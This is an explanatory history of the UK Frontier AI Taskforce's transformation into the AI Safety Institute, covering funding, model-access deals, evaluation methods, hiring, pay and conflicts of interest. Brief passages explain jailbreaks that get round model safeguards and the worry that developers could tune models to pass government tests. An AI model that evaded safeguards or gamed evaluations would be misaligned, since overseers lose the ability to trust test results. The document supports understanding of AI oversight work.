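# How the UK AI Security Institute's first research teams were formed, 2023–2024

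## What was the Frontier AI Taskforce?

The UK AI Security Institute is a government research body that tests the most capable AI models for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network. It began as the Frontier AI Taskforce, a small unit that ministers set up in the spring of 2023 inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), then a new ministry. A little over six months later, Rishi Sunak's government turned the Taskforce into a permanent institute, keeping its chair, advisory board and researchers.

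### From national capability to safety

The UK government first announced the taskforce in March 2023, in the Integrated Review Refresh, an update of the country's foreign and security strategy. The government cited ChatGPT and Google Bard as signs of what foundation models could do. Foundation models are AI systems that developers train on huge volumes of text, images or other data so that they can handle many different tasks. The taskforce was to advance "UK sovereign capability" in such models, roughly the country's own ability to build and use them, and to advise ministers directly. It did not start out as a safety body, and its description did not mention testing models for danger.

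Money followed on 24 April. In the UK government's *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce to help UK build and adopt*, a press release, Sunak and the Technology Secretary, Michelle Donelan, committed £100 million to what they now called the Foundation Model Taskforce. Safety did appear this time, though largely as a condition of growth: businesses and the public would have to trust these systems before they adopted them. Ministers meant to spend the money on computing infrastructure for foundation models and on buying AI for public services, with the first pilots due within six months. (DSIT's later account dates the unit's announcement to this April release and passes over the one in March.)

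The government modelled the unit on the Vaccine Taskforce of the COVID-19 pandemic. According to Tech Monitor, this meant the unit had delegated authority to make decisions, invest and suggest policy faster than government normally can.

By June the emphasis had shifted to safety. In *PM London Tech Week speech*, delivered on 12 June, Sunak (2023) said the £100 million was "more funding to AI safety than any other government" had committed. Ministers had announced the same £100 million seven weeks earlier for capability and public services as well, so it is a poor guide to what the UK spent on safety research alone.

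Six days after the speech, the government named Ian Hogarth as the taskforce's chair. According to the UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce*, Hogarth had founded the concert-listings start-up Songkick and the venture capital fund Plural, and had co-written an annual report on the state of AI since 2018. A key focus for the taskforce in the coming months would be safety research ahead of an international AI safety summit, which the UK was to host that autumn. In April, Hogarth had argued in the *Financial Times* that the corporate race towards "God-like" AI could, at worst, destroy humanity. TIME's *Ian Hogarth* (2023) adds that Hogarth had invested in more than 50 AI companies and was unpaid as chair. To limit conflicts of interest, Hogarth agreed to sell personal holdings in companies that built foundation models or safety tools for them.

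On 7 September the unit became the Frontier AI Taskforce. Ministers explained twelve days later, in a written statement published as the UK Parliament's *UK Artificial Intelligence Policy Update* (2023), that the new name acknowledged the unit's role in "evaluating risk at the frontier of AI". The UK government's *Frontier AI capabilities and risks discussion paper*, from October 2023, defines frontier AI as highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced models of the day, so a model that counted as frontier AI in 2023 might not count a year later.

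### One researcher in the department

Hogarth wrote in the first progress report of the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) that when he arrived in June, only one of DSIT's roughly 1,500 civil servants was a frontier AI researcher. That researcher had three years' experience in the field.

That researcher was Nitarshan Rajkumar, whom Donelan had recruited. Rajkumar had paused a PhD to join the department in April 2023. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Nitarshan Rajkumar*, a short biography, lists earlier work as an AI researcher at Mila, a research institute in Montréal, and as a software engineer at start-ups in San Francisco. The April date is slightly uncertain. When Rajkumar left the civil service in August 2024, he wrote of "two years" there, and UKTN's *AI Safety Institute co-creator leaves civil service* (2024) also gives two years as a policy adviser to DSIT and its predecessor,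 but April 2023 to August 2024 is only sixteen months. Either the two years are rounded up, or Rajkumar advised the government in some capacity before the post that Hogarth had in mind.

Rajkumar's job was to advise the Technology Secretary on AI policy, which suggests that nobody at DSIT was testing models full time in June 2023. Hogarth's count of one should be treated with care, because it covers a single department and comes from a report meant to show how far the unit had come. Downing Street had its own data science team, which helped the Taskforce with computing infrastructure. Still, the lack of expertise was serious enough that Hogarth measured the unit's progress by its researchers' combined years of frontier AI experience, which totalled 150 by the end of October.

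### The promise of model access

Sunak had also announced in his London Tech Week speech that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, the three frontier AI companies the government was then working with, had promised the UK "early or priority access" to their models for research and safety purposes. TIME's *Inside the U.K.'s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025) traces the promise to a May 2023 meeting at 10 Downing Street, where Sunak got the three chief executives to agree.

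Officials had negotiated the wording of the phrase with the companies but had not settled what it meant technically. Access could have meant getting the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained neural network, which are among an AI company's most valuable assets. It could also have meant a copy on secure government machines, or a connection to a model on the company's own computers, where staff might watch the government's tests. According to TIME, the government asked for the weights and the companies refused. Officials dropped the request once it became clear that they could run the tests they wanted through a chat interface.

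The remaining worry was that a company could see the tests and adjust its model to pass them. As a compromise, the companies agreed to keep no logs of the tests, and the testers agreed not to enter classified information. Geoffrey Irving, later the Institute's chief scientist, told TIME that testers worked within that limit by asking about a harmless virus instead of a dangerous one, because a model that can give detailed laboratory advice on the first can do so on the second.

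It is unclear when the access became usable. In the summer of 2023, Hogarth declined to tell TIME what the government had secured. In the second progress report of the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023), dated 30 October, he wrote that the unit had "been working in collaboration" with the companies to secure access, which suggests the work was unfinished days before the Taskforce became the Institute.

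Access was of little use to a department with one researcher, because someone had to decide what to ask a model, build the tests, and judge whether an answer about, say, cell cultures would help a novice. The companies had people who could do this, but Hogarth argued in the Frontier AI Taskforce's first report that tests needed a neutral third party, or companies would be "marking their own homework". DSIT's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the policy paper that founded the Institute, says that the companies ran most evaluations of the leading models internally and that outsiders could not verify the results. Some tests also required secret knowledge about weapons. *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update* (Donelan, 2023), a letter to a House of Lords committee, says that such tests might expose private companies to legal trouble.

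Cost was another reason to focus on safety research. Hogarth told TIME that companies were spending $100 million on a single training run, so the government could not compete in building frontier models. Safety research was far cheaper, and £100 million could pay for a substantial amount of it.

### What testing a model involves

An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI system can do or how well its protections work. Under DSIT's definition, it is not a pass-or-fail exam and does not set conditions for a model's release. The simplest evaluations are automated. A program asks the model a set of questions, sometimes hundreds, and scores the answers. These tests show where to look more closely, but the AI Safety Institute (2024) calls them broad but shallow.

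In red-teaming, experts in a field such as chemistry or computer security examine the model closely and try to draw out dangerous abilities or break its protections. They use the automated scores to help choose where to start.

Neither method shows whether the model would give a real attacker uplift, meaning extra ability beyond what existing tools such as search engines provide. *Our First Year*, by the Institute's director, Oliver (Ollie) Ilott, and its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, likens uplift studies to randomised controlled trials. In these studies, researchers recruit people who resemble the users they worry about, such as novices or computer science undergraduates, and measure whether AI helps them complete a potentially harmful task. A model gives no uplift if a web search would have found the same information just as quickly, even if the model's answer looks alarming.

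Safeguards are the measures that stop a model from giving harmful help, such as trained refusals and filters. They make test results harder to interpret, because a model may refuse a question about a toxin that it is able to answer. A "jailbreak", which is a prompt or technique that gets round the safeguards, may then produce the answer. Testers therefore need to find out both what the model can do and how much effort it takes to make it do so.

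An AI agent is a system that can plan over a longer period, act with little supervision and use tools such as a web browser. Most worries in 2023 were about models that supply knowledge. In the AI Security Institute's *Our fourth progress report* (2024), Hogarth described a further worry, that agents might help a malicious person act in the world at a speed or scale that person could not manage alone.

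Pre-deployment testing means evaluating a model before its developer releases it, while there is still time to fix problems. It depended on the developer's consent, because no UK law compelled a company to hand over an unreleased model. In November 2023, nine companies agreed to work with governments on tests before and after release. Hogarth (2024) announced on 5 February 2024 that pre-deployment testing had begun, in the third progress report, *AI Safety Institute*.

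A test can find a dangerous ability, but passing it does not certify that a model is safe. Irving told TIME that the science was not strong enough to "confidently rule out all risks".

### Who answered to whom

The Taskforce was formally an ordinary part of DSIT, although Hogarth liked to call it "a start-up inside government". According to the Frontier AI Taskforce's first report, it was subject to the Treasury's usual spending controls and the department's normal rules on conflicts of interest, and DSIT would report its spending in the department's annual accounts. Any delegated authority implied by the comparison with the Vaccine Taskforce did not include a separate budget outside DSIT's control.

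Hogarth, an outsider from the technology industry, chaired the taskforce and reported jointly to the Prime Minister and the Technology Secretary. Formal responsibility for the unit stayed with DSIT. The department's ministers answered to Parliament for it, and the permanent secretary, the department's most senior civil servant, was the accounting officer, who must justify the spending.

Ilott ran the civil service side as director. He had previously led the Prime Minister's domestic private office and, before that, the Cabinet Office's COVID strategy team in the first year of the pandemic. According to UK Parliament's record of the September statement, the research team sat alongside a team of civil servants under a "Senior Responsible Officer" who reported to the permanent secretary. Ministers did not name that officer, so it is unclear whether it was Ilott. Ilott stayed on as the Institute's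 founding director, according to Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director*.

The unit also had an advisory board, which Hogarth announced on 7 September with seven members. Two were AI researchers: Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner for work on deep learning, and Paul Christiano, who had run the language model alignment team at OpenAI. Three came from national security:

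- Anne Keast-Butler, director of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ
- Matt Collins, a deputy national security adviser
- Alex van Someren, the chief scientific adviser for national security

Helen Stokes-Lampard, a practising GP, had experience of how AI was entering public services. Matt Clifford, one of the Prime Minister's representatives for the summit, was vice-chair. The board only advised, but its membership shows how early the unit formed ties with the security agencies, whose knowledge it would need for tests on weapons and cyber-attacks.

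### What passed to the Institute

After its change of name, the Taskforce still had three jobs, which ministers listed in the September statement: to build safety research, to strengthen the UK's own AI capability, and to find uses for frontier models in the public sector. In the Institute's founding paper, DSIT assigned it the Taskforce's "safety research and evaluations" and kept the other two jobs in the department as policy functions. Markson (2023) also reported this division in *Government AI taskforce to become an institute*. The Institute was itself part of DSIT, so the split separated a research organisation from policy teams within one ministry.

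The Taskforce's researchers became the Institute's first staff. Hogarth remained chair, and the advisory board carried over. The government promised to maintain the Taskforce's 2024–25 funding level every year until the end of the decade, provided the Institute could show it still needed the money. The founding paper named four early areas for evaluation, from misuse to loss of control.

The Taskforce became the Institute on 2 November 2023. Donelan's letter of that date announces the founding paper's publication that day, and the paper makes the change "as of today". The last change of name came under a Labour government, when the Technology Secretary, Peter Kyle, replaced "Safety" with "Security" to signal a focus on serious risks such as weapons, cyber-attacks and crime. He announced this in the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*,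 and ruled out a focus on bias or freedom of speech.

The main dates are these:

- **March 2023:** the government announces a task force on foundation models.
- **24 April 2023:** the Foundation Model Taskforce receives its name and £100 million.
- **12 June 2023:** Sunak announces the companies' promise of model access.
- **18 June 2023:** the government names Hogarth as chair.
- **7 September 2023:** the unit becomes the Frontier AI Taskforce.
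- **26 October 2023:** Sunak announces plans for an AI Safety Institute.
- **2 November 2023:** the Taskforce becomes the AI Safety Institute.
- **14 February 2025:** the Institute becomes the AI Security Institute.

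## How did the government recruit AI researchers?

The Taskforce found its first researchers through a public appeal and word of mouth, and only later used ordinary job adverts. It borrowed academics and non-profit staff while it built its own team. Recruits got short contracts and a civil service salary, plus an allowance that could more than double it.

### From an open call to job adverts

Recruitment began in June 2023, when the government named Hogarth as chair. On Twitter, Hogarth asked AI specialists and safety researchers around the world to get in touch, and linked to a form where they could express interest without applying for a particular job. Someone unconnected to the unit shared the call in *UK Foundation Model Task Force expression of interest*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, where many people concerned about AI risk exchange ideas. Hogarth's team wanted people who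 had tested or trained large language models, or had studied their effects on society, and it was open to other ideas about what the unit should do. The safety summit was four and a half months away, which left little time to define and advertise each job.

Hogarth and Rajkumar did the first hiring themselves in July. Hogarth recalled one potential recruit telling them that they might get some good people but doubting they would ever get someone like Geoffrey Irving, who was then at Google DeepMind and agreed to join that December. In the Frontier AI Taskforce's October report, Hogarth thanked AI researchers who had been telling people they knew to join, and others who had used up goodwill with company leaders to promote the unit's work. Recruiting by personal recommendation is quick in a small field, but it favours people the recruiters' friends already know. The Taskforce never published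 how many researchers it recruited in each way.

Academics could join without giving up their posts. Yarin Gal became research director while remaining an associate professor at Oxford. David Krueger, an assistant professor at Cambridge, helped plan the research programme before the summit and returned to academia after six months. The Frontier AI Taskforce also took people on secondment, meaning they worked for it while still employed elsewhere. According to its September report, Divya Siddarth and Saffron Huang would be seconded from the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit they had co-founded, to help develop tests of models' social effects.

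These arrangements brought experts into the unit within weeks, but they could leave just as quickly. Rumman Chowdhury, who ran the non-profit Humane Intelligence, joined in October 2023. By February 2024 Chowdhury and the Institute had agreed to look for other ways of working together, partly so that Chowdhury could focus on other projects.

The government introduced formal job adverts gradually. In October 2023 the Taskforce was still collecting expressions of interest, but it had also posted vacancies for senior research engineers and senior software engineers on LinkedIn. By January 2024 it was recruiting research scientists, research engineers and software engineers through Civil Service Jobs, the government's vacancies site, according to a list on WiredGov. In May 2024 the Institute announced an office in San Francisco, partly to reach candidates in the United States.

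For one research post in 2024, the AI Safety Institute asked applicants for a CV and up to 500 words on questions such as which technical projects the government most needed to do in the next few months. Candidates could then face six more stages: a coding test with a 72-hour limit, a first interview, a take-home technical test, a second interview about that test, and two more interviews.

### How the pay worked

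In June 2024 the AI Safety Institute (2024) advertised for two senior software engineers, on fixed-term contracts or secondments of 18 to 24 months. The total salary was £65,000 to £135,000, depending on level. This was made up of a base salary of £35,720 and an allowance of £29,280 at the bottom of the range, level L3, and £68,770 and £66,230 at the top of L6.

The table compares that offer with those for the 2024 senior research scientist post and a 2025 level L7 post listed in IT Jobs Watch's *Research Scientist*.

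| Post | Base salary | Allowance | Total | Allowance as share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software engineer, lowest (2024) | £35,720 | £29,280 | £65,000 | 45% |
| Software engineer, highest (2024) | £68,770 | £66,230 | £135,000 | 49% |
| Senior research scientist, lowest (2024) | £54,710 | £50,290 | £105,000 | 48% |
| Senior research scientist, highest (2024) | £54,710 | £80,290 | £135,000 | 59% |
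| Research scientist, L7 (2025) | £68,770 | £76,230 | £145,000 | 53% |

The two highest salaries from 2024 both totalled £135,000, although their base salaries differed by £14,060. This suggests that the Institute set a researcher's total pay and used the allowance to make up the difference between that and the base salary. The Institute now calls this a "technical talent allowance". Its *Careers* page says that the allowance is part of normal pay and that staff can spend it as they like.

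The split between base salary and other pay affected pensions, because the department's pension contribution averaged 27% of base salary alone. A research scientist on £105,000 in total would get a contribution of £14,771 a year, or 14% of total pay.

The Institute's allowance for software engineers was very large by government standards. On the jobs board that carried the software engineer advert, the Ministry of Defence was offering a lead technical architect a base salary of £59,690 and a digital skills allowance of up to £15,300. The Institute's maximum allowance was more than four times that amount.

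The pay was low by AI industry standards. TIME reported in 2023 that world-leading machine learning researchers could earn up to several million dollars a year. In 2026, according to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, the Institute's staff could earn up to £145,000 (about $195,000), though senior leaders were exempt from that limit. Many had turned down multimillion-dollar packages to work there. At the same exchange rate, the £135,000 on offer in 2024 was worth about $180,000, roughly 9% of the pay of a researcher who left a $2 million job. That comparison applies to the most sought-after people, and a university researcher or an engineer at a small start-up would have given up far less.

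### Competing on mission

Hogarth wrote in the October report, "We can't compete on compensation, but we can compete on mission." The mission was to build the first team inside a G7 government that could evaluate the risks of frontier models. He acknowledged that researchers also valued the prestige of the leading AI organisations and what they could learn there. The Taskforce therefore promised them the same resources for safety work they would have at Anthropic, DeepMind or OpenAI, including access to models and enough computing power to study them.

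Hogarth's account of how well recruitment had gone changed within weeks. In TIME's September 2023 profile, he said that neither the budget nor competition from big technology companies had been a barrier, because a "community of researchers" had been waiting for a chance to do this kind of public service. At the end of October, he said the hardest challenge the Taskforce had faced was persuading leading researchers to join the government. One plausible explanation is that people who already wanted such a job came forward in the summer and the next group took more persuading.

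Some recruits expected to give up technical research as well as pay. In *Reflections on AISI* (2026), a farewell post, former research director Irving recalls thinking that leaving DeepMind meant setting aside technical safety research to advise on policy. AI developers had more computing power and deeper access to their own models, so Irving assumed that most of the important research belonged there. Irving later called this "a bad take", having found much more room for independent research than expected.

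### Hiring rules and exceptions

The civil service normally hires through fair and open competition, with safeguards against favouritism and bias. Peter Wallich, a former senior AI risk adviser at the Institute, argues in GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government* that some of these well-meant practices can make it harder to spot people with rare technical skills. They include name-blind recruitment, which hides applicants' identities from assessors, and standardised panels, which put every candidate through the same assessment. Much of the evidence of an AI researcher's ability is in papers and software published under their name, so assessors who cannot see the name may miss that evidence. Wallich adds that rigid promotion structures frustrate staff after they join.

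Security clearance was a further obstacle. According to the Institute's Careers page, the two lower levels of national security vetting usually require at least two years of recent residence in the UK, and Developed Vetting, the highest level, usually requires at least ten. Wallich says vetting can prevent experts who have not lived in the UK for long from sharing their knowledge in classified settings. For the two 2024 posts, the Institute asked only for a criminal record check and the government's baseline personnel check, so a newcomer to the country could pass. For the L7 post in 2025, it required Security Clearance, one of the levels that usually require two years of residence.

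Nationality rules also narrowed the field. Both 2024 posts were broadly open to British and Irish citizens and to some Commonwealth, European and Turkish nationals, but not to Americans. The Institute encouraged other candidates to apply anyway, because it might be able to bring them in on secondment from their employer or a third party. DSIT could not sponsor visas in the campaign for software engineers. The Institute can now hire technical staff of almost any nationality and sponsor their visas.

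The main legal way round the hiring rules is an exception from fair and open competition. The Civil Service Commission, which regulates appointments, can grant one under section 12 of the Constitutional Reform and Governance Act if the needs of the civil service justify it. The regulator's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026) describes how the Institute approached the Commission in 2024. The people the Institute wanted were used to starting work about a week after applying. DSIT argued that it had to build the team quickly and could not find the necessary skills elsewhere in government.

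The two bodies devised a pilot scheme of "Class Approvals", in which the Commission approved a category of appointments in advance. The Institute could then hire a small number of people, within limits on the type of role and how it chose them. The selection process had to include technical and behavioural interviews. The Commission monitored the results, expanded the pilot, raised the number of exceptions DSIT could use and later offered the same approach to other organisations.

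The Institute could use an exception and still advertise a job publicly. It labelled the contract for its senior research scientist "Temporary (not fair and open)", but it advertised the job and planned up to six tests and interviews, which would be hard to fit into a week. The Commission has not said how many people the Institute hired through the scheme or how much time the scheme saved. It publishes individual exceptions only at Pay Band 2 and above, roughly the level of a civil service director, so most researchers' appointments probably do not appear. The Institute approached the Commission in 2024, so the Taskforce could not have used the scheme to hire its first researchers in 2023, and the legal basis for those appointments is unclear.

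Research Professional News reported that the House of Commons science committee praised the Institute's "impressive and growing" team in May 2024 and urged the next government to keep empowering the Institute to recruit. Irving wrote in 2026 that friction with government had in many ways decreased, because an organisation that gets results by doing things differently tends to receive more freedom.

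### Measuring progress in years of experience

In February 2024 Hogarth said the Institute's "core KPI" (key performance indicator) was the research team's combined years of frontier AI experience. The table shows how quickly that total grew.

| Period | Change in total | Growth | Years added per week | Average growth per week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June to 7 September 2023 (11 weeks) | 3 to 50 | 17-fold | 4.3 | 29% |
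| 7 September to 30 October 2023 (7 weeks) | 50 to 150 | 3-fold | 14.3 | 17% |
| November 2023 to January 2024 (about 13 weeks) | 150 to 168 | 12% | 1.4 | 0.9% |

Hogarth gave the lengths of the 11-week and 7-week periods, while the 13-week figure assumes that the final period ran from the end of October to the end of January. The 17-fold increase is so large mainly because the department started with one person. Recruitment added the most years of experience per week just before the summit, and that rate then fell by about 90%.

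Departures explain part of that fall. Hogarth wrote that the Institute had used the months after the summit to "consolidate and strengthen the team", and both Krueger and Chowdhury left in this period. If their years dropped out of the total, new recruits must have brought in more than 18 years of experience. But the total can also rise without any hiring, because researchers who stay gain experience. A team of 23, the size Hogarth reported in February, would gain nearly six years in three months. If Hogarth updated everyone's experience each time, that could account for almost a third of the increase.

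The total of 168 years also doesn't show how senior the team was. If it covers the same people as the count of 23 researchers, the average is just over seven years each. That could describe a team of mid-career engineers, or a few veterans and many beginners.

It is also unclear which work counted, because Hogarth never defined a year of "frontier AI" experience. A year spent on deep learning theory may be of little help in building a test for cyber-attacks. He did not say whether a professor who kept a university post counted in full, or whether people on secondment counted at all. In the October report he credited "our research team and partners" together with hundreds of published papers. He attributed the 150 years to the research team alone, so there is no direct evidence that partners' staff inflated the total, but the many secondments and part-time posts blurred the boundary between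 the team and its partners.

Counting researchers' combined years of experience had some merit, because a headcount would have given a new graduate the same weight as the leader of a research group, and Hogarth needed to show that experienced people were willing to work for the government. However, he overstated the growth when he announced in October that the Taskforce had "tripled the capacity" of its research team. The only figure he gave for this was the rise from 50 to 150 years of experience, which does not mean the team could run three times as many tests. In the AI Security Institute's fourth progress report, from May 2024, he gave the number of researchers but no total for their experience.

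### Headcount and the 2024 target

In February 2024 Hogarth reported that the Institute had taken on 23 technical researchers and aimed to have 50 to 60 by the end of the year. By May it had more than 30, a net gain of a little over two a month. It then needed to add about three a month to reach 50 by the end of the year, or about four a month to reach 60.

Whether it succeeded on time is unknown. Ilott and Leung's November 2024 review of the Institute's first year gave no headcount. An undated job advert, the AI Safety Institute's *Deputy Director, Talent & Operations*, mentions around 250 staff, including civil servants as well as researchers and engineers. In late 2026, the AI Security Institute's *About* page listed more than 100 technical staff. The New York Times reported roughly 100 employees in May 2026, which fits the other figures only if the newspaper was counting technical staff.

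The Institute therefore almost certainly passed 60 sometime after May 2024. But the later figures are not strictly comparable with the target, because "technical staff" may include software engineers and others whom Hogarth did not count as technical researchers.

### Testers from the companies they test

By September 2023 the Taskforce had hired people with experience at DeepMind, Microsoft, non-profits and a university research centre. Senior recruits from OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed. Few people outside such companies had worked on the most advanced models, so a government that wanted expert testers had little choice but to hire from them. But a tester might own shares in a former employer, go easy on old colleagues or hope to return. Short contracts add to that last concern, because a researcher with 18 to 24 months in government will soon need another job, and the companies under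 test are obvious places to look.

Early criticism focused on money and personal ties. *Inside the UK's Frontier Artificial Intelligence Taskforce* (Byline Times, 2023), an investigation by the journalistic non-profit The Citizens, appeared just before the summit. The Citizens pointed out that two co-founders of DeepMind had invested in Entrepreneur First, a company co-founded by Matt Clifford, the advisory board's vice-chair. They also asked DSIT whether Paul Christiano, another board member, still had a financial interest in OpenAI, but got no reply. Another concern was the influence of effective altruism, a movement whose funders have supported much of the research on catastrophic AI risk. The article is openly hostile to the Taskforce and mostly concerns its advisers, who did not run tests. It documents connections but does not show that any of them changed a decision.

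The Taskforce formally dealt with conflicts of interest through DSIT's normal policy and the standard business appointment rules, which govern the jobs officials take after leaving government. Byline Times reported that the department did not respond when asked what this meant in practice.

Much more is known about Hogarth's own outside interests. *Ian Hogarth's declared outside interests*, a Department for Science, Innovation and Technology register last updated in February 2025, lists four investments that fell directly within the Taskforce's scope: Anthropic, Conjecture, Lakera and Stability AI. He disposed of his shares in the first three and arranged to receive no personal gain from those in Stability AI. He also sold his stake in Faculty, an AI company that became one of the Taskforce's partners, although the department did not consider Faculty within scope.

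The department set the sale price at what the investments were worth in June 2023, when Hogarth became chair, so that he could not profit from any later rise in their value. He also agreed to stay out of procurement decisions involving companies in which he had a financial interest, and not to share non-public information with his outside interests. Hogarth still works at his investment firm, Plural, but takes no part in its decisions to invest in companies directly within the Institute's scope.

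Hogarth probably gave up a great deal of money by selling his Anthropic shares. The New York Times reported that the company was worth about $4 billion at the start of 2023 and could soon be worth $900 billion. An early shareholder would not have gained the full 225-fold increase, because Anthropic issued new shares to later investors. Hogarth told the newspaper that he had a mortgage, "so it wasn't a trivial decision at all", and called the choice expensive but right.

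Hogarth's sale is good evidence that the department took its chair's conflicts of interest seriously. It reveals little about the researchers who ran the tests, because neither the Taskforce nor the Institute has said what rules apply to shares researchers may have kept from previous jobs. Selling shares also could not settle questions about the jobs people take later. In September 2026 Clifford resigned as chair of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a public research funder, after an MP raised a conflict-of-interest concern about his new role at Anthropic, according to Times Higher Education's *Matt Clifford resigns as Aria chair over Anthropic role* (2026). The Next Web's *Matt Clifford quits as ARIA chair over his Anthropic job* found no allegation or evidence of improper conduct.

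Even testers with no financial ties would depend on the companies for access to unreleased models. TIME reported that officials thought it far more important to keep the companies friendly than to antagonise them and risk losing that access. When the UK institute changed its name in 2025, the AI Now Institute called for evaluation "insulated from industry partnerships" in its *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition*. Conflict-of-interest rules for individual staff cannot provide this independence while testing relies on the companies' consent.

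## Who led the research?

Six people took senior research roles at the Taskforce or the Institute between September 2023 and the spring of 2024. Three came from universities, two from AI companies and one from a non-profit. Two of the six had left by February 2024. The leads of individual teams are much harder to identify.

| Leader | Came from | Announced | Role | Length of stay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
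| Yarin Gal | University of Oxford | 7 September 2023 | Research director | Into 2025 at least |
| David Krueger | University of Cambridge | 7 September 2023 | Helped plan the research programme | About six months |
| Jade Leung | OpenAI | 30 October 2023 | Chief technology officer from spring 2024 | Still there in late 2026, as vice-chair |
| Rumman Chowdhury | Humane Intelligence | 30 October 2023 | Societal impacts and safety infrastructure | About three months |
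| Chris Summerfield | University of Oxford | 23 January 2024 | Research director for societal impacts | Still there in late 2026 |
| Geoffrey Irving | Google DeepMind | 5 February 2024 | Research director, later chief scientist | April 2024 to 2026 |

### Gal and Krueger

Yarin Gal was the Taskforce's first research director. At Oxford he led the Applied and Theoretical Machine Learning Group, and he was known for Bayesian deep learning, which estimates how uncertain a neural network's answers are. That work won him a 2019 innovation award from MIT Technology Review, according to *Professor Yarin Gal appointed Research Director of UK AI taskforce* (2023), a notice from his Oxford college, Christ Church. The Frontier AI Taskforce justified the appointment only by calling him "a globally recognised leader in Machine Learning". His expertise in how far to trust a model's output made him a sensible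 choice to plan tests of models, although neither the Taskforce nor the college made that argument.

Neither gave Gal's reasons for joining. It is also unclear how much time he spent on the job, since he kept his Oxford post. In the summer of 2024 the AI Safety Institute expected its research scientists to work at least four days a week, but gave no figure for research directors.

Gal stayed for well over a year. He was still research director after the institute changed its name in February 2025, according to *Yarin Gal*, a staff page on the AI Security Institute's website. By late 2026 the institute's About page no longer listed him among its leaders, so he had probably stepped down.

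David Krueger arrived at the same time. His group at Cambridge worked on deep learning and AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their designers intend. The business news site BusinessCloud called his role "consultative", but also reported that he and Gal would build a team to investigate risks such as cyber-attacks.

Krueger's title is uncertain. He called himself a research director at the Taskforce in an interview for the University of Cambridge's *How can AI safety research reduce the risks of AI?* (2023), published on the first day of the summit. *David Krueger*, a profile by the Canadian research organisation CIFAR, gives him the same title, but Hogarth never used it for him in the progress reports. The Taskforce may have promoted him during the autumn, or the title may have been informal.

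In the Cambridge interview, Krueger shared Hogarth's concern about companies testing their own models. He also thought humanity was bad at making collective decisions and would fail to cope with AI without better global governance. He acknowledged that the tests he was helping to design might miss dangerous abilities that a new way of prompting could bring out, and that a model might behave unpredictably once someone trained it further or connected it to other tools.

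Krueger's return to academia and AI safety advocacy became public on 5 February 2024. Hogarth said Krueger had stayed six months, but the Taskforce had announced his role only five months earlier, so Krueger probably started in August 2023, unless Hogarth was rounding up. Krueger later moved to the University of Montreal and the Mila institute, where he works on reducing the risk that AI causes human extinction.

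### Leung and Chowdhury

Jade Leung, who later became the Institute's chief technology officer, had made her name in policy. She came from OpenAI, where she had led work on the governance of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could match people at most intellectual tasks. This work covered regulation, international governance and safety protocols for the company's upcoming models. The Frontier AI Taskforce recruited her as an expert in those protocols, and in the October report Hogarth recommended her doctoral thesis on AI governance.

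Leung told Perrigo, a TIME correspondent who profiled her, that she moved because she wanted a body that represented the public to decide how AI is governed. She thought such a body had to be outside the companies developing AI. She considered the chance to shape those decisions worth the pay cut.

Leung joined the AI Security Institute in October 2023 and probably became its chief technology officer between February and May 2024. In the Institute's own account, from May, Hogarth listed the appointment among the things it had done since February and gave October as the date she joined. Perrigo wrote that she left OpenAI in October to become chief technology officer, but Hogarth is more likely to be right because he was reporting a recent decision. Her title before the appointment is unclear. In February Hogarth named her as one of the experts applicants might want to work with, but did not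 count her among the three research directors.

Leung became one of the longest-serving early leaders. In August 2025 she also became the Prime Minister's AI adviser (UKTN, 2025). She still held both jobs in May 2026, according to The New York Times. By late 2026 she had given up the adviser's post and was the Institute's vice-chair.

Rumman Chowdhury joined at the same time as Leung. She ran Humane Intelligence and, in 2023, had led work on a large public red-teaming event for generative AI at DEF CON, a hacker conference. Before that, she had run Twitter's team on ethics, transparency and accountability in machine learning. The Taskforce wanted her for her expertise in evaluating social harms, and asked her to develop its work on societal impacts and what it called "safety infrastructure".

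Chowdhury's formal position was never clear. In the October report, Hogarth listed her as a recruit but later wrote that she would be "working with the Taskforce", and he did not call her a research director. In February, however, he described her as someone "who we announced as a Research Director in October". There may have been another announcement in October, or he may have been describing the role more formally in hindsight. Her exit looks more significant if the Institute lost one of its research directors than if a part-time arrangement with the head of a non-profit ended. Either way, her time there was short, because only 14 weeks separated the two reports.

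### Summerfield and Irving

Wadham College announced the next appointment in January 2024, two weeks before Hogarth did, in *Christopher Summerfield is appointed Research Director at the UK AI Safety Institute* (2024). Summerfield, a fellow of the college and a professor of cognitive neuroscience, was to lead the Institute's work on societal impacts. According to his University of Oxford staff profile, *Christopher Summerfield*, his group studies how people learn and make decisions. It uses neural networks as theories of human thought, studies the networks themselves, and investigates whether AI can help people cooperate and reach agreement.

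In making the case for Summerfield, Hogarth said that the professor had been thinking about these problems for years and had begun working with DeepMind when it was a small start-up. None of the announcements include Summerfield's own reasons for joining. Like Gal, he kept his Oxford post. In late 2026 he still led a laboratory there and was still a research director at the Institute, the only one of the original three whom it still listed.

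Geoffrey Irving had the longest record in AI safety of the three. He had led the Scalable Alignment Team at Google DeepMind and, before that, a team at OpenAI that worked on AGI safety and aligning language models. Earlier, at Google Brain, he had co-led a group building neural networks that prove theorems. He is best known for "debate", a proposed way to supervise AI systems more capable than people. In a debate, two systems argue opposite sides of a question, and a human judges which has the better case.

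Irving left DeepMind in December 2023, although UKTN's *AI Safety Institute recruits Google DeepMind researcher* (2024) described him in February as still working there. He recalls in *Reflections on AISI* that he officially started at the Institute in April 2024, after family travel and a mathematical side project. By then the Institute had published its areas for testing and begun pre-deployment tests, so he arrived too late to have led either piece of work.

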